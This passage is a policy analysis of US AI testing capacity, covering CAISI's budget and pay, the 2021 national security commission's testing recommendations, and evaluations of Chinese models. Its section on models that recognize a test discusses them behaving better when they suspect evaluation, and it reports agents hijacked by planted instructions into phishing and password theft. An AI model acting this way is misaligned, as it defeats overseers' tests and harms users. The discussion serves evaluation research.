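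A two-year term suits a project with a clear end, but it is short for a tester. If a recruit spends six months getting a clearance and learning how an agency works, a quarter of the term is gone before they are fully useful. When the tester leaves, the agency loses what they learned about how earlier versions of a system failed.

Staff cuts also weaken the safeguards that testers assume will be in place, such as human review. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reported in October that an information technology official at the Department of Agriculture no longer considered human review workable with the remaining staff.

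CAISI has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as CAISI's director. The department then selected Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Fall resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the head of NIST became acting director. By October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

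### Staff and pay at CAISI

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's current funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

Those sums pay for very few people. IFP estimates that each employee costs about $350,000 a year, including a salary of $195,200, benefits and other expenses. Adding 10 percent for overhead, then 10 percent for contracts and 8 percent for computing, brings the total to about $454,000 per person (350,000 × 1.1 × 1.18). At this rate, $10 million supports 22 people and $15 million supports 33. The administration has requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, enough for about 59. IFP thinks the center needs $84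 million, enough for about 185 people, to do everything the administration has assigned to it.

These figures estimate how many people the money would pay for, and a center that borrows staff or spends less on computing could employ more. The Commission also requested $21.5 million a year for responsible-AI officials and their staff in seven departments and agencies, which would pay for about 61 people at $350,000 each, or nearly nine per agency.

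The research scientist job that CAISI advertised in December 2025 paid between $120,579 and $195,200. The top figure is also the ceiling of the general federal pay scale in Washington that year. In the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the think tank compared federal pay with total compensation at AI companies. New PhDs there often earn twice the cap that applies to the overwhelming majority of government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much. If that cap is $195,200, the comparison looks like this:

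| Position | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| CAISI research scientist, bottom of range | $120,579 |
| CAISI research scientist, top of range | $195,200 |
| New PhD at an AI company, often | about $390,000 |
| Senior researcher at an AI company | about $976,000 or more |

The company figures are for total compensation, which can include shares, so the gap in salary alone is smaller. NIST can also pay some senior specialists above the usual ceiling. Even so, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of the federal pay scales at around $250,000.

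Most civilians who test AI for the Defense Department's CDAO presumably face similar limits, but they are hard to count. *The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce*, a paper from CSET, the Georgetown center that Matheny once directed, found that the department had not consistently defined AI talent and had concentrated on recruiting a narrow group of technical specialists. If the department does not know which of its employees have AI skills, it may advertise for testers when it already employs capable people in other jobs.

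More staff would cost little by the department's standards. The Institute for Defense Analyses estimated that 5,000 additional digital specialists would cost about $500 million a year in salaries, or about $100,000 each. At that rate, a hundred more testers would cost $10 million a year, though people qualified to test the most advanced models would cost considerably more.

### Whether pay was the main obstacle

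The America First Policy Institute disagrees with the Commission's order of priorities. It lists pay first among the reasons the government cannot meet its need for AI experts, and says federal pay is a fraction of what industry offers even to "median AI talent". It partly agrees with the Commission about the causes, since it also blames slow hiring and rules that keep modern AI tools out of agencies. The Federation of American Scientists adds that researchers may own shares in private AI companies, which complicates government employment even for those who would accept the salary.

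The Commission's best evidence comes from people who have taken large pay cuts. According to the federation, many top industry researchers have looked for university posts, despite much lower salaries, because they want to choose their own problems and publish the results. Burns had worked at two leading AI companies and was willing to run CAISI; the obstacle was the Commerce Department, not the salary. But one would-be director's willingness is weak evidence of what it takes to hire thirty engineers.

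How much pay matters depends on how many people the government needs. Suppose 1,000 people in the country can design a good test of a frontier model, and 4 percent of them would work for federal pay (both numbers are invented). Those 40 people could fill a center of 33, so a small testing office does not have to match market pay. A center of 185 would need 18.5 percent of the experts, and it could hardly attract that many without paying more. The Commission wanted a digital workforce much larger than CAISI, so pay should have worried it more than it did.

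The same example shows why the quality of the work matters to a small office. If half of the 40 would refuse a job in which they could not publish, only 20 would be left, too few even for the 22 posts that $10 million supports. In June 2026, Senator Budd's office wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. There may be good security reasons to keep some results secret, but the center has lost one of its few advantages over employers that pay more.

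The record since 2021 supports the Commission's view that researchers will accept less money for worthwhile work. It does not show that pay was the smaller problem, especially for the most sought-after researchers, and the gap between government and company pay has become harder to dismiss as companies compete for them. The Commission concentrated on hiring technologists and giving them good tools. It said little about how firing the technologists already in government would affect recruitment, a problem that became serious in 2025.

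Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish CAISI in law and authorize funding for it. The bill would make CAISI's position more secure, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. CAISI has also invited experts to work with it as guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. This arrangement could bring in people who do not want a federal job.

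The Federation of American Scientists would go further and avoid the federal pay scale by having the Commerce Department sponsor a national AI laboratory run by an outside organization, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The laboratory could offer competitive pay and let its researchers publish. Recent laboratories of this type took about 18 months to set up. Commerce would first have to show that it had enough expertise to evaluate the laboratory's work, so it would still need some experts on government pay.

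## How far the report foresaw the testing of frontier models

The commissioners warned of AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered diseases, two of the dangers for which governments now test AI models, but they did not propose testing whether a model could help someone cause either. CAISI now recruits scientists to test frontier models, which private companies build and sell to almost anyone. When the commissioners asked for more technical staff in 2021, they knew about GPT-3, the best-known model of this kind at the time. OpenAI had released it the year before, and it could draft an essay, answer questions or write a short program on request.

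### Language models and general AI

The commissioners mentioned language models in *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the introduction to the technology that precedes the first chapter of NSCAI's final report. They wrote that five years earlier, few people would have predicted systems whose text was "almost indistinguishable from human prose". They cited *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), in which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described GPT-3. The commissioners used this example to show how hard AI is to forecast, and they drew no conclusions about testing.

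NSCAI's January 2021 draft has a little more on language systems. In a table of current applications, the commission noted that these systems could answer questions, write passages to fit a context and generate computer code from a spoken or written description. One of its sources was a news story about a developer who had used GPT-3 to make an app that builds websites on request. The table lists all this as a single application, and others include monitoring livestock for signs of illness and planning city traffic.

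Two of the commissioners' notes conflict, which they did not remark on. In one, they listed the limitations of machine learning, including that developers train models for narrow tasks and that the models do not generalize to related ones. Two notes later, they cited the GPT-3 paper, whose main finding was that the model could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in the request, with no retraining. GPT-3 did many of those tasks badly, so the commissioners' description was fair for AI in general in 2021, though it no longer fit GPT-3.

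The commissioners did see AI as a whole as very broad. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* applied to AI Thomas Edison's description of electricity as "a field of fields". The commissioners thought of AI as a general technology from which engineers would build systems that each had a particular job, much as electricity runs both motors and lamps. GPT-3, however, was a single system that could do many different jobs.

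Horvitz and colleagues came close to describing how such products work in the April 2021 Key Considerations, which referred to "base models that are later retrained and fine-tuned for specific tasks". Many companies now use general-purpose models this way. The phrase appears in a recommendation for research on privacy, where the concern is whether people have consented to the use of their data. Horvitz and colleagues did not ask who should test the base model, or whether a fault in it would reach every system built on it.

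The January draft is cautious about artificial general intelligence. It describes a debate between researchers who expected a few specific breakthroughs to produce human-like ability and others who expected AI to become more general gradually. The commissioners thought general AI would greatly affect the economy, society and security. They judged breakthroughs to be "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but wanted the United States to keep working toward them.

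Many experts shared this view. A panel described all state-of-the-art AI applications as narrow in AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?*, part of a 2021 study based at Stanford University. Defense analysts at the research organization CNA thought general AI was probably many decades off, if it was possible at all. Their *AI and Autonomy in War* treated its risks as fundamentally different from those of the narrow systems militaries were using.

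There was also contrary evidence at the time. Researchers who discussed GPT-3 at a Stanford workshop in October 2020 agreed that it was edging closer to general intelligence than most AI systems, according to Stanford HAI's *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*. They noted that its possible uses and misuses were hard to list because it had so many abilities and users were likely to discover more.

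That second observation mattered more for testing than any forecast about human-level AI. The Commission's method begins with a product's intended use, so a tester who cannot list the product's uses cannot follow it. GPT-3 posed this problem regardless of how far away human-level AI was.

### Dangers the commissioners named

In chapter 1 of its final report, NSCAI defined a threat as an adversary's capability combined with a vulnerability that could lead to harm. Under this definition, the government can study the adversary or repair the vulnerability, and the commissioners recommended both. They did not consider examining the commercial product that might give an adversary the capability.

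The gap is clearest in the commission's treatment of cyberattacks. The commission wrote that AI tools could already find vulnerabilities, hide malicious software and choose targets, and that machine learning could help attackers at every phase of a campaign. It asked agencies to install sensors, share information faster and use AI to defend their networks. It also called for "large-scale, instrumented, and realistic testing" of the AI systems used for defense. An agency that followed this advice would learn how well its defenses worked against the attacks it tried, but not whether a company's new model had made those attacks easier to carry out.

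The commissioners foresaw the misuse of AI in biology and propaganda, but the measures they recommended against it apply after someone has built the harmful tool. They warned that AI might let someone engineer a pathogen to be more lethal or to target people with a particular genetic profile. In response, they recommended a broader National Biodefense Strategy and public warnings about foreign companies that collect genetic data. They also foresaw a rival sending a million propaganda messages, each fitted to its reader. They wanted a government center to counter such campaigns, research on detecting fake media, and standards for certifying where a recording came from.

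In July 2026 the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which had no connection with the NSCAI, added AI to its list of technology priorities. The commission's report, *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), called for investment in evaluating models and in safeguards, as well as in disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. The biodefense commission had evidence that the NSCAI's commissioners lacked in 2021. It reported that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had access to a frontier model. Researchers could get this result only by testing the model. Someone with a better plan would still have to obtain materials and make the laboratory work succeed.

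The 2021 commissioners gave part of the reasoning for such trials. In their January draft, they warned that many national security uses of AI would need "only modest resources and good, but not great, expertise". They expected the risk of reckless use by criminals, terrorists and rogue states to grow as tools spread. These concerns lead readily to measuring how much a given tool helps a person with little expertise.

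The NSCAI's final report discusses loss of control mainly in connection with war. Chapter 4, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes how a conflict could escalate without anyone intending it. A weapon might malfunction, people or machines might misread a signal, or two countries' autonomous systems might interact in ways that nobody had tested. Because these systems act quickly, leaders would have less time to stop the fighting. The commissioners asked the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons and to seek the same promise from Russia and China.

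Researchers who worry about loss of control today often mean that a capable system could pursue goals its developers did not intend and resist correction. The Commission's material on reward hacking and badly specified objectives is closer to this concern than chapter 4 is. The remedies in chapter 4 are diplomatic, apart from research on verifying arms agreements and preventing the spread of autonomous weapons.

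The commissioners also faced a problem that model testers face now. They opposed a ban on autonomous weapons partly because countries had no feasible way to show one another that their weapons "possess or lack certain capabilities". Inspectors would have needed access to the underlying code, which no military would give them. A government that wants to know whether a private model lacks a dangerous ability also needs access to the model, and even with full access, the absence of an ability is hard to prove.

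### System testing and frontier model testing compared

The two kinds of testing share many techniques but serve different decisions.

| | Testing in the Commission's report | Frontier model testing |
|---|---|---|
| What testers examine | A system with a stated use | A general model with no fixed use |
| Who owns it | Usually the agency that buys or builds it | A private developer |
| What starts the test | A purchase, an update or a new setting | A new model, often before its release |
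| What counts as failure | Falling short of a requirement | Being able to help cause serious harm |
| Who can act on the result | The agency, by fixing, restricting or rejecting the system | Mainly the developer, unless a law or agreement gives the government a say |

The same score can mean opposite things in the two columns. Suppose a model finds 90 percent of the planted flaws in a set of programs. It passes the test for an agency that wants to repair its own software and needs 80 percent. Someone assessing the danger of releasing the model would see that score as a reason for concern, because an attacker could use the model to find flaws in other people's software.

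An agency's decision also has limited reach. A truck detector that the Army rejects may have no other customers, but the developer of a rejected general-purpose model can still sell it to everyone else, including the people the Army is worried about. Analysts at Harvard's Belfer Center, writing about AI and biotechnology, described the safeguards on frontier models as mostly voluntary. A government tester who finds a dangerous ability may therefore have to persuade the developer to act.

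The division is imperfect. The third-party test centers the Commission proposed would have examined systems owned by others, and the Commission wanted tests to continue after a purchase. An agency that buys a frontier model also has good reason to test it for its own purposes. But every test the Commission proposed started from something the government was using or planned to use.

### Putting a general-purpose model through the Commission's steps

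Suppose an agency wants to use a commercial model to plan deliveries of spare parts (the model and all the numbers in this example are invented). The model reads stock records, predicts shortages and places orders by itself. Its maker also sells it to the public, who use it for programming, schoolwork, medical questions and much else.

The agency can write down how it intends to use the model, as the Commission asked. It can list possible failures, such as ordering the wrong part or emptying a warehouse, and set limits on each. It can also compare the model's orders with those of experienced staff. The Commission's approach works about as well for this use as it would for any other software, and these steps would still be necessary even if the model had passed every dangerous-capability evaluation.

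Testing the model as a whole is harder for the agency. Horvitz and colleagues define a reliable system as one that performs as intended "within the intended domain of use". The spare-parts system has such a domain, but people decide what to use the underlying model for. If a label stated that testers had approved the model for ordering parts, the public would still learn nothing about how it answers questions on virology.

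Representative data, the Commission's basic tool, would not help much either. Suppose the public sends the model a million requests a day, and one in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon. The model then receives ten such requests a day. If it gives useful help with 5 percent of them, it helps with one every two days on average. A tester who draws 1,000 ordinary requests at random has a 99 percent chance of drawing no weapons request at all (0.99999^1,000 ≈ 0.99), and will probably report no failures.

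If the tester writes 100 weapons requests instead, the chance of seeing at least one useful answer is more than 99 percent (1 − 0.95^100). This is red teaming, one of the Commission's methods, and it needs almost no change to work here. The agency could also add "gives useful help with a biological weapon" to its list of forbidden outcomes, since the Commission wanted some outcomes forbidden for every system. But someone would have had to think of adding it, because the examples in the Key Considerations come from privacy, fairness, human rights and the law of war.

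A dangerous-capability evaluation covers what a model does in use, as a list of forbidden outcomes does, but also what it could do if someone removed its safeguards. A model that refuses all 100 requests passes a test based on the list, but it may still be able to answer them once the safeguards are gone. Testers need to know whether it can if a thief could copy the model or if the developer plans to let people download it. They may have to examine a version that the developer has not trained to refuse, which an ordinary customer cannot obtain.

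The Commission's tests of human-machine teams also apply to frontier models, though less obviously. Horvitz and colleagues wanted to know whether a person working with a system does better than either alone. Researchers ask much the same question when they measure how much a model helps a novice plan an attack. They give one group the model and another only the internet, and experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote each one.

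Suppose each group has 40 people, and 12 people with the model write a plan that experts consider workable, compared with six without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 18, so the model may have made no difference. With 160 people in each group and the same proportions, the margin falls to about nine points and the result is clear. Defense testers' long experience with small samples is useful here, but they would have to get used to hoping that the model gives people no advantage.

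Tests of how systems interact also apply to frontier models, but they take more work. The Commission worried about chains of systems in which one depends on another's output. If the agency runs 20 copies of the model as separate agents that order, ship and pay for parts, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and testers cannot try every situation for every group. The older chain of tracking and targeting systems exchanged data in fixed formats, such as a confidence score, so a tester could look for values that the next system would mishandle. Agents that exchange ordinary written messages can pass on almost anything, including a mistaken belief or an instruction planted by an attacker. Because tests then cover a smaller share of what can happen, the Commission's advice to monitor the combined systems in use becomes more important.

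Monitoring works well for the agency's own orders, because the agency can record what the model buys and retest it whenever the developer releases a new version. But the agency sees only its own use. The developer has the records of everyone else's, and nobody has records from copies that people run on their own computers. Monitoring also reveals a dangerous ability only after someone has tried to use it. An agency can tolerate the expense of discovering a bad delivery schedule while the model is in use, but discovering a biological weapon that way is too late, so governments want to test new models before release.

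### Models that may recognize a test

The commissioners assumed that a system would behave in the field as it did in the test if the conditions were similar enough. They knew that the conditions often differed, and much of their advice was about making tests more realistic. But a model that can recognize a test might behave differently even when the task, the data and the operators are the same, and the Commission's steps do not address this problem.

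The idea that a system might behave differently when tested was not new in 2021. Six years earlier, US regulators had found that Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Volkswagen's engineers had written that behavior into the software, so an inspector with the code could in principle have found the instruction. But a language model may behave this way without its developers intending it, and its code may contain no such instruction.

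Testers now have to take the problem seriously, because some language models have written during a test that they might be in one. Good behavior in that test is weaker evidence of how the model would behave when it didn't suspect a test, although the remark doesn't show that the suspicion improved its behavior.

How much weaker the evidence is depends on how much suspicion changes a model's behavior, which is unknown. In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If such a model misbehaves in 2 percent of real tasks and suspects a test in 96 percent of trials (both figures are invented), only 12 of 300 trials can reveal the problem, and the chance that all 300 go well is 78 percent (0.98^12). If the model never suspected a test, that chance would be about 0.2 percent (0.98^300). Three hundred clean trials would ordinarily justify 95 percent confidence in a failure rate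 below 1 percent, but here they would be the most likely result for a model with a failure rate of 2 percent.

The 4 percent of trials in which the model did not suspect a test are probably not a fair sample of real use, because they may be the easiest or least tempting cases. Running 7,500 trials instead of 300 would therefore probably not make up for the loss. Testers would do better to make the tests harder to recognize, study the model's internal workings, or compare its behavior in tests with records of real use. Only the last resembles the monitoring that the Commission recommended, and an outside tester can do it only if the developer shares the records.

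### What three civil-society groups asked for in 2020

The commissioners invited public comments in May 2020. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, which are all concerned with the long-term risks of AI, responded jointly that September in *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). They objected to the commissioners' statement in the Interim Report that technical hurdles must not become "excuses for inaction". The groups thought that military and political pressure was more likely to push the Defense Department into using systems too early.

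They asked the department to test autonomous systems for "tail risks", very unlikely but catastrophic failures such as a mass-casualty accident or a major escalation of a war. They wanted it to pay particular attention to machines that interact with other machines. They said the department should shorten its testing only in highly specific and unusual circumstances, and that an outside body such as the GAO should review the test process periodically. They also asked officials to define a specific use for each AI technology before developing it, reward red teaming, and write safety standards into contracts.

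Rare, catastrophic failures are difficult to test for by trial alone. To support a claim that a system fails this way less than once in a million uses, testers would need about three million trials without such a failure, so they would normally have to rely on simulation, formal proofs and limits on what the system can do. The groups did not say which methods to use, but they pointed out that average error rates can look excellent even when the worst failure is intolerable.

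The final report matches some of these requests. NSCAI called for "aggressive stress testing", continuous testing and assurance that systems would perform properly when they interacted with people and other systems. Like the groups, the commissioners favored keeping nuclear weapons under human control and holding talks with Russia and China, as chapter 4 sets out. The groups had also urged them to move biological dangers from a series of separate papers into their main work, and the commissioners included engineered pathogens among the main threats.

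The overlap doesn't prove that the submission changed anyone's mind. It may only mean that people who studied the same subject had similar concerns. The commissioners had published their advice on red teaming and combined systems in July, two months before the groups wrote, and the groups quoted some of it approvingly. Human control of nuclear weapons was already US policy. In June, one of the Commission's papers on the pandemic had warned of a pathogen engineered as a weapon.

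Unlike the groups, the commissioners did not give the GAO or any other outside body the job of reviewing test procedures. The groups also wanted intelligence forecasters to pay particular attention to the possible arrival of general AI "in coming years or decades", given its tremendous risk. Four months later, the commissioners' draft instead put the breakthroughs decades away.

Even these groups did not ask the government to test private developers' models. Their testing proposals concerned systems that the Defense Department would use, and they insisted on a specific use for each technology, which would have been hard to apply to GPT-3. They feared general AI more than the commissioners did, but that fear had not led them to propose testing the commercial models that were already becoming more general.

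### A near miss or a different project

Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier worked at OpenAI, largely made that connection within months. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, published in August 2021, they argued that traditional regulation was too slow for AI and that governments should build a permanent capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. One purpose was to notice early when systems gained strategically important abilities or when developers released harmful systems.

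Whittlestone and Clark considered AI development as a whole, so their plan covered models that no agency intended to buy. They did not set out a full program of dangerous-capability evaluations before each release. Their paper came out five months after the final report, so the commissioners could not have read it. But it did not rely on any discovery made in those months, and it shows that well-informed people could see in 2021 that the government needed to measure private AI.

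The commissioners appear to have come close to the same conclusion, since they had most of what they needed to reach it. They had written about GPT-3, AI-assisted hacking, engineered pathogens and the spread of powerful tools to people with little expertise. They wanted outside test centers, red teams to attack AI systems, and a civilian agency to develop measurements. But they did not ask NIST to find out how the most general models could help an attacker, which would have connected the threats in chapter 1 to the tests in chapter 7.

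The Commission's mandate allowed it to discuss tests of private models, so the mandate does not explain the omission. Congress had defined AI to include systems "designed to think or act like a human". According to the three groups' submission, it had also told the Commission to consider how AI would evolve and what mechanisms could manage it.

The commissioners wanted tests so that officials could adopt AI with confidence. In their January draft, they wrote that most AI progress should remain with companies and universities, and they presented the government mainly as an investor and a better customer. A program to look for dangers in American companies' best models would have required more than another request to NIST. It would have needed access to the models before release and a plan for responding to bad results, and it could have delayed the companies that the commissioners were counting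 on to stay ahead of China.

The second reading explains more of the report. The report's requests for test ranges, metrics, staff and records all rest on the assumption that the government tests what it uses, and the civil-society groups most worried about general AI shared that assumption. The report's methods came close to those needed for frontier models. Red teaming, tests of people working with machines, and monitoring all transfer, though each needs changes.

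The government could still have made a modest start without new powers. OpenAI was already selling online access to GPT-3 in 2021, and a few government scientists could have used it to practice measuring what a general model can do. They could have reported anything dangerous they found to OpenAI, though the company would not have had to act on it.

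## What the US AI Safety Institute and its successor inherited

Some of the US AI Safety Institute's work resembled what the Commission had recommended, but this is weak evidence that the Commission influenced it. The commissioners had taken red teaming from computer security and much of their vocabulary from weapons testing, and the institute's scientists could have used the same sources. Better evidence would be a document that cites the Commission, a law whose wording both used, a person who worked for both, or a test method with a recorded history. An office that passed from one to the other would also be better evidence, but none passed directly because the Commission closed two years before the institute opened.

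### Why the institute was placed at NIST

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 assigned NIST work on AI testing and required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety, announced the US AI Safety Institute. The White House said the institute would be part of NIST, put the agency's AI Risk Management Framework into practice and evaluate dangerous capabilities.

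Congress had ordered that framework in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, apparently without prompting from the Commission. The executive order does not cite the Commission. It took its definition of AI from the same act, rather than using the older definition Congress had given the Commission. It also used the term "dual-use foundation models". Stanford researchers had coined "foundation model" in August 2021, five months after the Commission's final report.

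NIST suited the job for much the same reason it had suited the commissioners. It measures things and does not punish anyone, so a company could show it an unreleased model without handing evidence to a regulator. But anyone who wanted a civilian agency to measure AI would have thought of NIST, so the choice is weak evidence of the commission's influence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) instead describes the testing program as the Biden administration's counterpart to the safety institutes in Britain and the European Union.

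### What the commissioners did next

Matheny has the best-documented connection to the new testing. He joined the Biden White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security and became president of the research organization RAND in 2022. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers had helped draft the executive order, including its reporting requirements for developers.

Matheny, a former commissioner, ran an organization that helped write the order. But the Commission never asked companies to report test results for models the government was not buying. Matheny had studied catastrophic risks before he joined the Commission, and his own concerns may have influenced his work in both jobs.

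Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project in 2021 to continue the Commission's work as a private organization. Ylli Bajraktari, the Commission's executive director, became its chief executive. In 2023 the project and a Johns Hopkins laboratory published a method for identifying the uses of AI that matter most to society. They judged AI by its use, as the Commission had. Horvitz stayed at Microsoft and joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. These roles are not evidence that any of the three shaped the institute.

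Paul Christiano, who became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, had worked at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a team at the center tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself without human help. That team later became METR, an independent evaluator. Christiano therefore brought the institute direct experience in testing models for dangerous capabilities, a kind of testing the Commission had not proposed.

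### The $32 billion

The clearest citation of the Commission is in a roadmap for AI policy that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and three colleagues published in May 2024. The senators urged Congress to reach, as soon as possible, the spending level the Commission had proposed, at least $32 billion a year for AI outside defense. Their funding list included NIST's testing infrastructure and the AI Safety Institute. Schmidt had attended the first of the closed forums that the senators held before writing the roadmap.

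The citation came six months after the White House announced the institute, so it cannot explain the institute's design. It also had little effect on the budget. The center still receives $10 million a year, which is about 0.03 percent of $32 billion.

### Where the tests came from

The recorded origins of the institute's early tests are mostly British. The British government set up a task force on frontier AI in June 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) that November. In April 2024 the US and British governments agreed to develop tests together. By the end of the year their institutes had jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release.

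The American team tested OpenAI's o1 on 40 public cybersecurity challenges. The model solved 18, and the best earlier model solved 14. With so few challenges, that difference could easily be luck.

CAISI's later reports name the source of almost every part of a test. CAISI (2026) listed many of them when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds ExploitBench.

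| Part of the test | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Inspect, software that runs a model as an agent | UK AISI |
| Item response theory, a way to combine scores | Psychological and educational testing |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, 285 hacking challenges | CAISI, from an Arizona State University collection |
| ExploitBench, attacks on a browser component | Carnegie Mellon University |
| FrontierScience, expert science problems | OpenAI |
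| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | ARC Prize Foundation |
| PortBench, translating programs between languages | CAISI |

Neither the Commission nor the Defense Department appears in the right-hand column. The department may still have contributed, because CAISI worked with other federal agencies to build some of the private benchmarks for its 2025 evaluations.

CAISI's simulated computer networks, which testers call cyber ranges, are the part of its work that looks most like defense practice. The military has had a National Cyber Range since before the Commission existed. But the British institute, UK AISI, was already using such networks regularly. It separates narrow tasks, which test one hacking skill at a time, from ranges, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself.

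### Security agencies take a share of the testing

In October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI that divided the testing of frontier models by type of danger. The National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications and protects military networks, would run classified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks. The Energy Department, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, would test for nuclear and radiological risks. Energy, the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute would plan classified tests for chemical and biological weapons. The institute would also be AI companies' main contact with the government and lead the voluntary, unclassified tests.

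Dividing the testing among agencies has a practical basis. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know how to build one, and few people at NIST are allowed to have that knowledge. The same is true of some cyberattacks. But this division also means that several agencies examine a company's model, and each sees only part of what the model can do.

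A companion document set rules for national security agencies' own use of AI, including risk assessments and tests in realistic conditions for the most consequential uses. These rules are much closer to the Commission's recommendations than the tests of private models are.

The following month the institute set up and chaired a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its members came from the Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health departments, and included the NSA and the CDAO. In 2020 the CDAO's predecessor, the JAIC, had compared its own practices with the Commission's Key Considerations. TRAINS therefore gave people familiar with the Commission's advice a regular way to pass it on, but there is no record that they passed on any method this way.

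### The renaming and the tests of Chinese models

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, but the institute survived. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated June 3, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and called the center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". It stayed at NIST and remained the companies' main contact. Its list of duties, now on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, limits its risk evaluations to "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The duties also include assessing foreign models and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation.

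The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. The first appeared in September. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It measured several weaknesses:

- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
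- With a common trick for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models.
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". A comparison commissioned to inform policy on a rival deserves some suspicion, especially when a cabinet secretary announces the result this way. But the design of the later tests is reassuring. CAISI chose its benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results, a precaution the Commission had not asked agencies to take. It also published findings unfavorable to American companies. In 2025 it had found an American model 35 percent cheaper to run than DeepSeek's best at similar performance, but by May 2026 DeepSeek's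 new model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

The V4 evaluation also shows why a government might want its own tests. DeepSeek's published scores put V4 on par with American models about two months old, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
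| GPQA-Diamond (public science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming tasks) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (private programming tasks) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek V4 trails Opus 4.6 by one point on the public science questions and by 16 points on the private programming tasks. Its training data may have contained some of the public questions, or DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks on which the model did best. Either would make DeepSeek's figures look better than CAISI's.

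CAISI combines such scores by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it is 50 percent when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every 200 points multiply the odds of success by about three. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12.5 (3^2.3), so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50 percent chance of solving. A single number for ability hides differences between subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, matched an American model from December in overall ability and one from February in hacking.

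In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the company planned to let anyone download it. One test, ExploitBench, measured how far the model could get toward taking over a machine using each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 took over the machine with none of the flaws, while the best American models did so with 20 on average.

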